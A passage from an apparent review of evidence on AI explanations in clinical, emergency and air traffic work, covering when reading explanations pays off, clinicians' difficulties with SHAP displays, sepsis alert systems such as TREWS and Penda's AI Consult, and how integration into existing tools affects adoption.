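| None | 7.2 seconds |
| A wrong decision costs twice as much (L = 1,200) | 14.4 seconds |
| The explanation reveals nine errors in ten (d = 0.9) | 43.2 seconds |
| The expert already doubts this piece of advice (q = 0.4) | 64.8 seconds |
| The explanation discredits correct advice twice as often (f = 0.04) | −3.6 seconds |
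| The AI is wrong only one time in twenty (q = 0.05) | −2.4 seconds |

Here, 20 seconds of reading isn't worthwhile even if the stakes double, but it easily is if the explanation exposes most errors. In the last two rows, the explanation does harm even if reading it takes no time, because it leads the expert to reject more good advice than bad. With the original values of d and f, this happens when the AI is wrong less than about 6% of the time. A more accurate model therefore weakens the case for reading every explanation, although an expert can still gain a lot by reading those attached to advice that looks odd.

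The inequality assumes that an expert who spots an error then makes the right decision without further work, but in practice the expert may have to start the case again. Ward staff also don't know the values of q and d. They form an impression of both values from experience, and if the first dozen explanations they open are uninformative, they will probably stop opening them.

### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

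Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help with a decision only to the extent that they let the person check whether the AI's answer is correct. A maze is ideal for this kind of checking because following a proposed route is much quicker than finding one.

A review of 29 results from earlier experiments compared people working with an AI and its explanations against the people alone and the AI alone. It classified 24 of the results as cases where the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of those, the combination did not outperform both the people and the AI alone. In the other three, people did as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five results, the explanation did allow verification, and the combination outperformed both every time.

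That split is clean enough to raise some suspicion. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, after the outcomes had been published. Four of the five successes came from question answering, where a passage of text can settle the answer, and the fifth came from the maze work. The only hospital task, on treating sepsis, was among the 21 failures. Beating both the person and the AI is also a demanding test, and an explanation could be useful without passing it. Still, nothing in their collection contradicts the claim.

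Whether an explanation settles the question matters more than what kind of explanation it is. Fok and Weld compare two cases in which an AI highlights text. A highlighted sentence naming Ulm, from a trusted source, is enough to answer where Albert Einstein was born. Highlighted praise for a film's special effects is weak evidence that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

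An explanation can also answer only part of the question. If the task is to find the nearest of a maze's three exits, Fok and Weld expect that showing a route to one exit would barely help, because it gives no information about the other two. They expect that showing the shortest route to each exit would help. The reasons given in Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles had the same gap, because they could not rule out a better medicine.

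Feature attributions rarely let an expert verify that the AI's answer is correct. At best they expose a blatant flaw, as when a lung cancer model highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom improves a decision. The AI is often wrong for a plausible reason, so the explanation looks fine, which makes d low in the inequality. The AI can also be right for a bad reason, so the expert rejects a correct answer, which raises f. Even an expert who avoids that mistake has to work through the case unaided and saves no time.

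Clinical predictions are also difficult because nobody can check them when they are made. Even if the surgical patient in the invented example stays well, the 30% estimate could still have been right. Air traffic controllers may find checking easier. If software proposes a heading and draws where both aircraft will be over the next ten minutes, a controller can see whether they stay 5 nautical miles apart. This is much more like checking a maze solution than checking a sepsis score, although wind or the pilots' actions can still make the projection wrong.

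Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, whether an explanation helps someone check the model's answer matters more than whether it reflects how the model reached that answer. They accept that faithful explanations are valuable for debugging a model or learning over time how it tends to behave.

Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by how each case turned out, which is how most experimenters measure overreliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible even in the rare case where it errs. They would call reliance appropriate if the person defers whenever the AI can be expected to do better. By that standard, a dispatcher who skips the explanation from a system with an excellent record has not necessarily been careless, even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

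### What hospital staff find hard

Clinicians mostly complain that the display is hard to read. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies from 2020 to 2024 of hospital staff's views on systems with explanations. Five studies specifically described using SHAP, and four reported that participants had difficulty with SHAP plots or values. One participant complained of "too many dots in the plot". Another, looking at scores for inputs that changed over time, said, "I am not a mathematician". In a children's intensive care unit, a clinician worried about the "mental gymnastics" that a display would require at three in the morning.

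Staff also disliked decimals, which suggested more precision than the evidence could support. Negative percentages and percentages that didn't add up to 100 confused them, and SHAP produces both by design. For example, the surgical patient's two scores add up to 22, so a nurse who expects shares of a whole will wonder what accounts for the other 78.

Participants wanted a short summary first, with more detail on request. They asked for similar inputs to be grouped and the largest contributions to be listed first, and one suggested hiding any input that contributed less than 1%. Hiding these inputs would shorten reading time, but it could also hide a small input that reveals a fault in the model.

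In nine of the studies, staff wanted explanations mainly to check the output. For example, dietitians using a malnutrition score looked at the contributing factors when they questioned the score. Their doubt suggests a higher chance of error, so the inequality supports this selective reading.

More recent evidence on SHAP suggests the opposite. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, showed 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians the tool's display for real, anonymised cases, with and without SHAP scores. Across 240 assessments, eight per clinician, they interpreted the scores correctly in 235 (98%) and said every time that the scores improved their understanding of how the algorithm reached its result. All 30 preferred the version with scores.

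The two findings are less contradictory than they look because the studies differed in what they tested and how. Most of the systems in the review were prototypes, some with crowded plots, and the complaints came from interviews in which people could object to anything. Watson and colleagues tested one display from an authorised product in structured sessions where the task was to interpret the scores. Their result shows that nurses and doctors can read SHAP scores when asked to, but not that they would read them during a busy shift. The mathematics is therefore probably not the obstacle.

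### Where physicians look

Interviews and comprehension tests can't show whether people pay attention to explanations with a patient in front of them. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues fitted 19 intensive-care physicians with eye-tracking glasses in a hospital's simulation suite. The patient was a mannequin simulating sepsis, surrounded by a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a large screen for the AI.

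Each physician examined the patient and prescribed doses of fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The screen then showed the AI's recommended doses along with four explanations, and the physician could change the prescription. Some recommendations were safe and others deliberately extreme. Each scenario took 5.4 minutes on average.

Physicians fixated on the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 in safe scenarios. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. Physicians blinked 24 times a minute when looking at the AI's output and 12 times a minute when looking at the patient, chart and monitor. People usually blink less when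 they concentrate, so the physicians may have been reading the AI's output less closely.

The explanations could have done little to help the physicians spot unsafe advice, because the researchers had used identical ones for the safe and unsafe versions of each scenario. In the terms of the inequality, d was close to zero, so the physicians had little reason to read on. They seem to have recognised some of the extreme doses without help. Their final vasopressor doses differed from unsafe advice by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but from safe advice by only 0.04. There was no such difference for fluid.

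Afterwards, the physicians rated the explanations' usefulness at an average of 3.2 out of 4. Their ratings of each explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. Eye-tracking is also limited, since a person can stare at a chart without understanding it, but a hospital that relied only on the ratings would have overestimated how much the explanations mattered.

### One tool, used differently by juniors and seniors

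Making a display easier to use does not always make the work faster. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, which plots a patient's predicted risk over successive visits, lists the inputs that contributed most and adds a summary written by a language model. The participants were 16 kidney and obstetric staff, from medical students to chief physicians. Each assessed five patients with AICare and five with a static version of the same records, estimating dialysis patients' risk of death within a year or pregnant women's risk of premature birth. These judgements are not urgent, and participants took about two minutes on each patient.

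The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a score from 0 to 100 that averages people's ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Only 12 participants had usable recordings for timing, and the researchers could compare accuracy for only eight.

| Measure | With AICare | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (16 people) | 41.6 | 47.5 |
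| Confidence, out of 5 (16 people) | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Seconds per case, everyone timed (12 people) | 118 | 113 |
| Seconds per case, juniors (3 people) | 75 | 111 |
| Seconds per case, seniors (9 people) | 132 | 114 |
| Accuracy (8 people) | 72.5% | 62.5% |

The changes in workload and confidence are unlikely to be due to chance. None of the differences in time or accuracy reached statistical significance. The comparison was with plain records, so the lower workload could also have come from the charts or the prediction, with the explanation adding little.

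Seniors inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as juniors, and compared past trends with current values about four times as often. Zhu and colleagues think seniors were testing the AI's logic, while juniors used the display to structure their own analysis. With only three juniors, other explanations are just as possible. The juniors may have been quicker because the chart spared them a search through tables, or because they accepted what it showed. The three juniors in the accuracy comparison scored lower with AICare (60%) than without it (73%). That result is not reassuring, but it is far too little data to settle the matter.

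Some errors took little effort to catch. A chief physician needed only a glance at the record to see that the written summary had flagged a digestive disease whose recorded value was zero. She said that a doctor cannot trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense. An obscure weighting of a blood marker is much harder to refute, and whether clinicians accept it depends on how well it matches their own reasoning.

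*Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines how AI explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency, accuracy and perceptions, and how the explanations fit into diagnosis and treatment.

### Charts or conversation

A language model can answer questions in plain words, which might save an expert from interpreting a chart. Two manufacturing experiments compared these approaches. They concerned access to factory data rather than explanations of an AI's advice, but the reader similarly has to find the relevant facts and judge whether they support a decision.

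Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, gave 20 people, mostly computing students, a chatbot and a dashboard for simulated factory decisions. Fifteen said they would use the chatbot when speed mattered, and three chose the dashboard. When they needed to be confident in the answer, 18 chose the dashboard and nobody chose the chatbot (the rest said both). Some participants who doubted the chatbot repeated a question to see whether the answer changed. This takes up some of the time the chatbot saves, and a consistent answer can still be wrong.

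In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) tested 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries on three tasks of increasing difficulty. Each manager used only one of the interfaces. The workload column gives the chatbot's advantage in the statistical model's units, where zero means no difference.

| Task | Chatbot's workload advantage | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard |
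|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.74 | 81 s | 118 s | 93% | 86% |
| Medium | 0.91 | 209 s | 181 s | 87% | 83% |
| Hard | 0.78 | 380 s | 339 s | 47% | 50% |

The chatbot was clearly faster only on the easy task, which was to find the day with the lowest energy consumption and took just one question. On the other two tasks the dashboard was faster on average, but the difference could be due to chance. There was no reliable overall difference in accuracy. The harder tasks required people to combine several figures, which a dashboard keeps in view, while a chatbot's earlier answers scroll away. However, everyone did the tasks in the same order, so managers with the dashboard may also have improved with practice. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a current one would probably answer better but still give its answers one after another.

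The hospital evidence is mostly consistent with this. Staff in Van Dort and colleagues' review preferred tables and graphs to paragraphs for critical data, and the maze-solvers were not helped by written directions. Text seems to work best for short answers to specific questions, and pictures for comparisons. A dispatcher would have to type questions to a chatbot while questioning the caller, so a few words that appear without a request are probably better for that job than a chatbot or a picture.

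### Why workload and time can diverge

On the hard factory task, managers with the chatbot reported a lower workload but were no faster. AICare's users also found the work easier without finishing sooner. Figliè and colleagues cite earlier work showing that perceived effort, time and accuracy don't necessarily change together.

People can put the effort they save into other parts of the task. A senior physician who no longer has to assemble a trend from a table may use the spare attention to question the AI, so the work feels easier but takes just as long. That may be worthwhile when considering a dialysis patient's yearly outlook, but it would be a problem for a controller with a minute to act.

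The effort can also shift to a part of the job that feels less tiring. Waiting for a chatbot's reply and reading it takes time but little concentration, while searching a dense dashboard is tiring even when it is quick. Someone who stops checking the AI will also report less effort, whether or not the explanation helped them understand. A lower workload score can therefore reflect either better understanding or overreliance.

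The score is also hard to interpret because it averages six ratings. If frustration alone fell by 36 points, the average would fall by 6, about as much as it did with AICare, with no change in mental demand. Figliè and colleagues note recent criticism that researchers often use the index without being clear about what it measures in modern software. Average times can also mislead in time-critical work. If one alert in ten is confusing, and an explanation takes 60 seconds for those alerts and 5 for the rest, the average is about 10 seconds, but the long delays will tend to fall on the cases where the expert most needs to decide.

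## Placing explanations inside the tools experts already use

An explanation that takes five seconds to read takes much longer to use if the expert has to log in to a second program to find it. Developers therefore try to put the AI's advice, and the reasons for it, into software that experts already have open, such as a hospital's electronic health record or an air traffic controller's radar display. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "integrability" for how far a system can become part of clinical work with minimal disruption. This requires more than interoperability, the technical ability of systems to exchange data. For example, a sepsis model may receive every blood test from the record correctly but show its alert on a screen that nurses don't check.

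Integration takes five steps, and each can fail separately. The table follows them for the surgical patient in the invented example.

| Step | When it works | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Data reach the model | The laboratory sends her lactate as soon as it has a result | The model uses this morning's value, or a nurse has to type in the new one |
| The output appears on a screen already in use | The alert opens in her health record | The nurse needs a second login |
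| The reason sits beside the output | "Lactate, breathing rate" stands next to the 30% | The reasons are on another page |
| The next action is available there | A doctor can order antibiotics from the same page | The alert comes with nothing to do, or suggests a test the hospital can't run |
| The software records the response | "Reviewed, check again in an hour" silences the alert for an hour | The alert returns whenever someone opens her record |

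### Where integration breaks

Manual data entry alone seems to be enough to stop some clinicians using a prediction model. In *Unremarkable AI*, Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019) studied three American hospitals whose heart teams decide which patients should receive a mechanical pump. One team chose a prediction model supported by good trial evidence, and a nurse practitioner entered every patient's data by hand before the weekly meeting. The team stopped using it after a year, when two journal articles reported that the model was "horribly mis-calibrated", meaning that its predicted risks did not match what happened to patients. A clinician also complained about the amount of typing. The hospital's record system contained four other prediction models, which the team never used because each required someone to enter all of a patient's data.

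Data that arrive automatically can still be wrong. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians for *From 911 to Hospital*, and 19 described information becoming distorted as it passed from caller to dispatcher to crew. One had gone to calls about abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. A model that relied on the dispatcher's notes would base its output on the same error, and an explanation that listed "abdominal pain" would still look sensible.

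Data can also arrive late, especially when everyone is busy. Volunteer firefighters in Upper Austria built FireOPS, a platform that shows incidents, vehicles and hydrants on a shared map. Wallner, Riegler and colleagues (2026) report in *FireOPS* that the provincial server's alarm feed degrades when many incidents happen at once. The developers added a second route that picks up the same alarms from the radio network. A hospital model has the same problem if the laboratory falls behind on a busy night. If the explanation showed the time of each measurement, the nurse could at least see that a lactate value was six hours old.

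A decision support system can be connected to the patient record and still get in the way on screen. Liu and colleagues describe a study of rural Chinese clinics in which the window of one such system covered a third of the screen every time a clinician opened a patient's record. Clinicians minimised it to reach the fields underneath.

Yang and colleagues designed software that would prepare the slides for the heart team's meeting and put a small chart of the patient's predicted survival in one corner. Doctors could ignore the chart when it matched their judgment, and it might make them pause when it did not. The senior doctors rarely made these decisions at a computer, so the meeting was one of the few occasions when they would see a prediction. None of the 17 team members interviewed objected to including it. But the hospitals would not allow the researchers to show real patients' cases,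 and clinicians responded to the invented ones with long, awkward silences, so the researchers could not establish whether the chart would interrupt a discussion at the right moments. A weekly meeting also gives people far more time than a sepsis alert does.

An ambulance crew may have no suitable screen. Hou and colleagues listed 18 technologies that their interviewees used, from radios to ventilators, and judged that 16 needed both eyes and hands. Fifteen of the 25 clinicians worried that AI would add to their mental load or disrupt their attention. The researchers suggest spoken output, which would let the crew keep their eyes on the patient but could be hard to hear at a noisy scene. Few interviewees had used AI on a call, so their views are mostly expectations about imagined tools.

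Some advice appears on the right screen, but clinicians cannot act on it. The system in the Chinese clinics recommended laboratory tests that the clinics could not perform and medicines that they did not stock, and clinicians often ignored it. The heart teams' chart predicted how long a patient would live if surgeons implanted the pump "now", but surgeons would almost never operate on the day of the meeting. When the chart predicted that one patient would live 21 days after surgery, a clinician asked whether they could just wait. Clinicians also wanted to know which risk factors they could change, which feature attribution does not show.

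The last step, recording the response, gives information to colleagues as well as to the software. During a flood in September 2024, volunteers could not reply to alarms in FireOPS, so commanders had to call station chiefs or wait for radio messages to estimate how many people were coming. The developers later added "coming" and "not coming" buttons.

Recorded responses can mislead, too. In the fire service's log of the flood, only 262 of 375 vehicle dispatches had an arrival time, because crews had to press a button to record it. The recorded departure time was identical to the dispatch time in 373 of the 375 cases, so the software had evidently copied it. A hospital's log could be misleading in a similar way if its software marked an explanation as read whenever the page containing it opened.

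### A sepsis alert inside the health record

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine learning system for detecting sepsis, is one of the best-documented attempts to get all five steps right. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it, and a 285-bed community hospital in the northeastern United States used it in its emergency department from November 2017 and on all inpatient units from March 2018. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes the system and its users' experiences.

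The hospital's health record already had a sepsis alert, a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met at least two criteria for widespread inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. Staff found it imprecise, and it kept reappearing for patients whose diagnosis was already clear. One physician called it "irritating" because it prompted them to reorder lactate every time they opened the chart, even after a clinician had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. The hospital turned the pop-up off when it introduced TREWS.

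TREWS has its own page in the record, with sections for the nurse's assessment, the doctor's evaluation and treatment. When an alert appears, the doctor can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information is available, and can order treatment on the same page. The page also lists the measurements the model uses and stars the most important ones. To choose them, the software replaces each of the patient's values in turn with the population average and stars those whose replacement changes the predicted risk most. This is a simple form of feature attribution, but staff see no scores or ranking, so they don't have to interpret the decimals and negative percentages that confused people in Van Dort and colleagues' review.

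Clinicians also persuaded the developers to have the hospital's version hold back some alerts until the patient had a sign of organ dysfunction that staff could verify. The model could have raised these alerts earlier, but the delay means a doctor who goes to the bedside can find evidence for or against them. Henry and colleagues think clinicians may reject alerts that come too early to verify and lose trust in the system.

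Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and generated 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 encounters. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours, and 89% overall. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. By comparison, Henry and colleagues cite earlier systems whose users responded to only 6% to 45% of alerts, and others that needed dedicated staff, such as Duke University's Sepsis Watch.

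These figures are unusually high, but an evaluation shows only that someone responded to the alert, not that anyone looked at the stars. It also does not show when the patient was treated, since a busy doctor may order antibiotics first and fill in the evaluation later. If the evaluation did come first, the 47% of alerts without one after an hour would be a concern, because guidelines recommend treating probable sepsis within about an hour.

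The interviews suggest the stars played a small part. Between October 2018 and April 2019, the researchers spoke to 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months. Clinicians had too little time to explore details such as feature importance, and they did not think understanding the system's logic in an individual case would change their decision. Most could not explain how TREWS differed from the old rules, and some wrongly believed it still checked measurements against fixed thresholds.

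The clinicians had other reasons to trust the system. They had watched it work on many patients, and colleagues or department heads had recommended it. Some wanted to read validation studies, and an emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in them resembled the physician's own. The developers attended staff meetings, answered questions and adjusted the system. All of this happened when clinicians had time for it, rather than while they were making decisions. This supports the view that experts need validation more than explanation.

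The interviews can't settle that question, though. Every participant had the stars available, so nobody knows how they would have felt about an alert without reasons. People also aren't always aware of what influences them, and participants may not have thought of glancing at a starred lactate value as using an explanation. After six months, they had probably learned which measurements usually mattered.

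The developers of TREWS were studying their own system, and the authors' affiliations include Johns Hopkins and a company, Bayesian Health. The researchers could not compare TREWS directly with the old pop-up because the hospital lacked records of its alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* classes the main evaluation of TREWS as a cohort study, meaning nobody randomly assigned patients or clinicians to go without it.

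### Alert fatigue and the choice of when to interrupt

Alert fatigue is the loss of responsiveness that sets in when people receive too many alerts that don't matter. It depends on how often alerts are right and on how often each one repeats. If a share p of alerted patients have the condition, and each patient's alert appears r times, then staff see an average of

r / p

alerts for every real case. With TREWS's 38% and no repeats, this comes to 2.6. Henry and colleagues report that rules like those behind the old pop-up were right less than 20% of the time at other hospitals, which means at least five alerts per real case. If each of those alerts appeared four times, staff would see 20. At 30 seconds each, they would spend ten minutes on alerts for every patient with sepsis, compared with about 80 seconds for TREWS. The repeats and the 30 seconds are invented, but the calculation shows why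 recording a dismissal can save more time than shortening the explanation.

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that sends clinicians' notes to a language model and returns feedback in the health record. The tool comments on almost everything a clinician writes. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool was developed. Several of the paper's authors work for Penda and others for OpenAI, which makes the model.

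In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button in the record when they wanted feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct, useful advice. Putting the button in the record was not enough, because clinicians still had to recognise that they needed help, and someone who has missed a diagnosis may see no reason to ask.

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with automatic checks. When a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the model reviews the notes so far. It returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks moderate concerns that the clinician may open or ignore. A red warning appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

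Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. Running the check whenever the clinician left a field solved this but caused a fault in testing. Acknowledging a red warning counted as leaving the field the clinician was now typing in, so the software sent the unfinished text for another check. This could produce another red warning, and then another. The engineers fixed this by stopping acknowledgements from triggering checks.

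Penda also had to decide which problems should trigger a red warning. Missing vital signs did, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Missing details of the patient's history initially did too. Those warnings were reasonable, but there were so many that clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically to avoid them, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It also chose speed over the more careful answers that slower reasoning models might give, because feedback is of little use after the clinician has made a decision.

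The share of visits that initially drew a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that drew fewer warnings, possibly without treating patients differently. Even at 35%, about one visit in three has a compulsory interruption, which staff at a busier clinic might not tolerate.

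A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch signs of a heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. A service might accept many unnecessary interruptions for the sake of cases like this, but one memorable success is little evidence of how often the interruptions help.

### Explanations on the radar screen

Air traffic controllers can't safely look away from their main display for long. TAPAS, a European research project, built AI prototypes for two air traffic control jobs with very different time constraints. Operational staff from ENAIRE, Spain's air navigation service, tried them in simulations using 2019 traffic. Valle, Lema and colleagues report the results in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*.

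The first task was planning the next day's air traffic. The AI looked for sectors of airspace where demand would exceed capacity and proposed delays or lower flight levels to relieve them. It treated each flight as a separate decision maker that could extend its ground delay by up to ten minutes at each ten-minute step of a simulated day. A second model, a decision tree, learned to imitate these choices and showed the factors for and against each one. Planners had their normal planning tool on one screen and the explanations on another.

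After a three-day exercise, the planners said they could find the information they needed, though it was sometimes unclear how to get to the explanations. They also had far more information than they wanted. For example, they could follow each step the algorithm took to reach its solution, but said they would not consult this during operations. They thought it would probably be useful in training and certification. For daily work they preferred totals, such as the delay saved and the number of flights affected, with the option of tracing a result to individual flights.

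Some of the difficulty came from the proposed solution. Planners normally deal with one overloaded sector at a time, but the AI tried to solve all of them together, and planners had to accept or reject the whole package. They did not object to the new approach as long as it treated airlines and countries fairly. But an explanation of one flight's delay is little help to a planner who agrees with only half the package and cannot accept that half separately.

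The planners also already relied on CASA, an algorithm run by the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol. It automatically allocates the delays needed to keep traffic within capacity. Planners cannot see how it reaches its results, but they trust it because it solves the problem. They work a day ahead, so lack of time is unlikely to be the only reason for their limited interest in explanations. Years of satisfactory results seem to have made explanations less necessary.

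Several months later, the project tested the second job, resolving conflicts between aircraft. The software projected flights ten minutes ahead and received new data every 30 seconds. For each conflict, it listed the aircraft involved, the time remaining, how close the aircraft would come and a ranked set of possible instructions. The designers left out a separate explanation of the model's reasoning because they expected that controllers would have little time for it and would understand the conflicts and solutions without it.

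The project first showed this information on a second screen, then moved it into the radar display. The experts found the change very useful because it let them keep their eyes on the traffic. They wanted other things removed, such as a graphical view of the conflicting flight paths, which added little to what the radar already showed. They said they mainly needed the aircraft's identities, the time left, the closest distance, the best solution and the point at which the aircraft should return to its planned route. They preferred to see one solution first and look for others if they wanted them. Most said that more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding, given their experience and the short time available.

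Valle and colleagues conclude that users need to trust the system more than they need explanations. They add that seeing the effect of a proposed solution before accepting it builds trust better than an explanation does. This preview is arguably an explanation in Fok and Weld's sense, because it lets a controller check the solution. The trials therefore support leaving out the model's internal reasoning more than they support leaving out all reasons.

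The evidence about the radar display comes from questionnaires, observation and discussions after each exercise. The researchers do not report reaction times, errors or use of the advice before and after the move from the second screen. The trials for each job lasted three days, and the conflict trials covered one sector at a time without the second controller who would normally help. The trials show what controllers preferred in a simulation, but they don't establish that the display would be adopted in practice.

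### Whether integration causes adoption

TREWS is weaker evidence for integration than it appears, because the pop-up it replaced was also inside the health record. Staff found the pop-up irritating but used TREWS, so being in the record cannot explain the difference. When the hospital switched, it changed the model, the timing of alerts, the way to dismiss them and the training all at once. Any of these changes could have raised the response rate, as could the attention staff received from the development team.

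Comparing TREWS with the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes from a major supplier of health records software, has the same difficulty. According to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The commentary credits TREWS's better results largely to clinicians' involvement in its design, but notes that the systems also differed in their training data, the definition of what they predicted, their settings and their institutional support. Accuracy may also explain the difference, since staff might reasonably ignore alerts that are usually wrong, wherever they appear. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports an independent test in which the Epic model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

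Researchers have also reviewed trials of many systems to find the features that make decision support succeed. Kawamoto and colleagues published an early and influential review of this kind in 2005. These reviews measured success by changes in care or in patients' health, which doesn't distinguish a system that nobody used from one that was used but didn't help.

In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) found 55 studies, published between 2000 and 2020, that reported how often clinicians used a system when they had the opportunity. On average, clinicians did so 34% of the time (95% interval 23% to 47%). Yet in 47 of the 55 studies (85%) the system was integrated into existing software, and in 52 it gave advice when and where it was needed. This basic kind of integration is clearly not enough to get people to use a system.

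The researchers then compared 52 features of the systems and their introduction. Two clearly predicted greater use:

- Someone had formally checked whether the necessary patient data were available and good enough. The odds of use were about three times higher for these systems.
- The project had identified other obstacles to the desired behaviour, such as the cost of a medicine, and tried to remove them. The odds were about five times higher, although only seven of the 58 systems in the analysis had this feature.

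Both estimates are very uncertain, and the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory. Their final model included neither presenting the system's reasoning nor delivering advice automatically in the workflow, but those features may still be useful. When nearly every system gives advice at the point of need, there are too few exceptions for a statistical comparison to show what happens without it. Only 12% of otherwise eligible studies reported use at all, and data from the rest could change the results.

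Other reviews offer little support for the workflow claim. *Benefits of Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which covers long-term conditions, found that 13 of 17 stand-alone systems met their objectives (76%), compared with 21 of 32 integrated ones (66%). With so few systems, the difference could easily be chance, and the objectives varied between studies. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* summarises an analysis of 162 randomised trials in which the more successful systems tended to advise patients as well as clinicians, and to require a reason from anyone who overrode a recommendation. Requiring a reason deliberately adds work, which fits poorly with the idea that the best support disrupts people least. Across 122 studies in another analysis, decision support raised the share of patients receiving the desired care by only 5.8 percentage points. Most of these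 systems predate current AI, but clinicians still have crowded screens and too little time.

Evidence on medical AI itself is even more limited. Liu and colleagues found 22 studies, published since 2020, of how health professionals regard explainability and integrability. Seventeen were qualitative, and the only quantitative study that dealt with integration was Fogliato and colleagues' experiment on the timing of AI advice, which involved just 19 radiologists. Professionals consistently told interviewers that poor integration would discourage them from using AI. They probably know their own work well enough for this to count as evidence, but what people say would discourage them is a weak guide to what they use months later. The same caution applies to *Towards Trustable Intelligent Clinical Decision Support Systems*, in which Leist, Profitlich and colleagues report that 11 ophthalmologists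 felt a prototype combining records and eye scans in one interface would make them more efficient.

Penda's experience comes closer to a test, because the clinics moved from a button to automatic checks in the same record system. But use of the two versions can't be compared, because the second checks every visit and requires a click on red warnings, so full coverage no longer depends on the clinician's choice. Penda also worked to persuade clinicians to use the new version, and Korom and colleagues found that its effect grew after that effort began.

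A randomised trial of AI Consult followed in 2026. ReachMD reports that 52 clinical officers had the tool and 51 used the same record system without it. Treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better clinical decisions but no significant change in short-term patient outcomes. The trial's design isolates the effect of having the AI, not the effect of integrating it. To isolate the effect of integration, researchers would have to give both groups the same model and explanations, put them in the record for one group and in a separate program for the other, and log voluntary use for months, which none of the studies described here did.

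Adoption can also change while integration stays much the same. The number of fire brigades using FireOPS rose from 3 to 71 in the second half of 2024, which included the flood. Between January and August 2025, no more than three brigades joined in any month. Growth picked up again around the time of two awards and the release of a public app, and by May 2026 the platform had 132 brigades. The shared map had been available throughout. Wallner and colleagues, who develop the platform, say they draw no causal conclusions from the curve, but they suggest that public recognition made adoption seem less risky to other brigades.

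The evidence that poor integration can prevent use is stronger than the evidence that good integration leads to it. The heart team had access to four prediction models but didn't use them because of the typing, which is fairly direct evidence of the problem, though from one hospital. Kouri and colleagues' finding about data quality also supports this. Without such obstacles, clinicians may see an explanation, but they can still decide that the alert is usually wrong, that the reason adds nothing or that someone else should deal with it.

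## Who needs the explanation, when, and when the work itself must change

Most of the explanations described so far appear while experts are making a decision, when they have the least time to read them. The same experts may need reasons later, to write a report or answer a supervisor, and colleagues who never saw the advice may need them more. Interviews with air traffic controllers and intensive-care staff suggest that developers should decide who an explanation is for before deciding what it looks like. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, a sepsis system that gave no reasons came into regular use, largely because the hospital changed who received its alerts.

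### What controllers want explanations for

For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries, three of whom were also instructors. The controllers were asked to imagine a busy sector in which an AI system had detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. The researchers then asked whether they would need an explanation for each of 11 purposes, nine of which are in the table.

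| Purpose | Controllers who wanted an explanation, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Writing a report | 8 |
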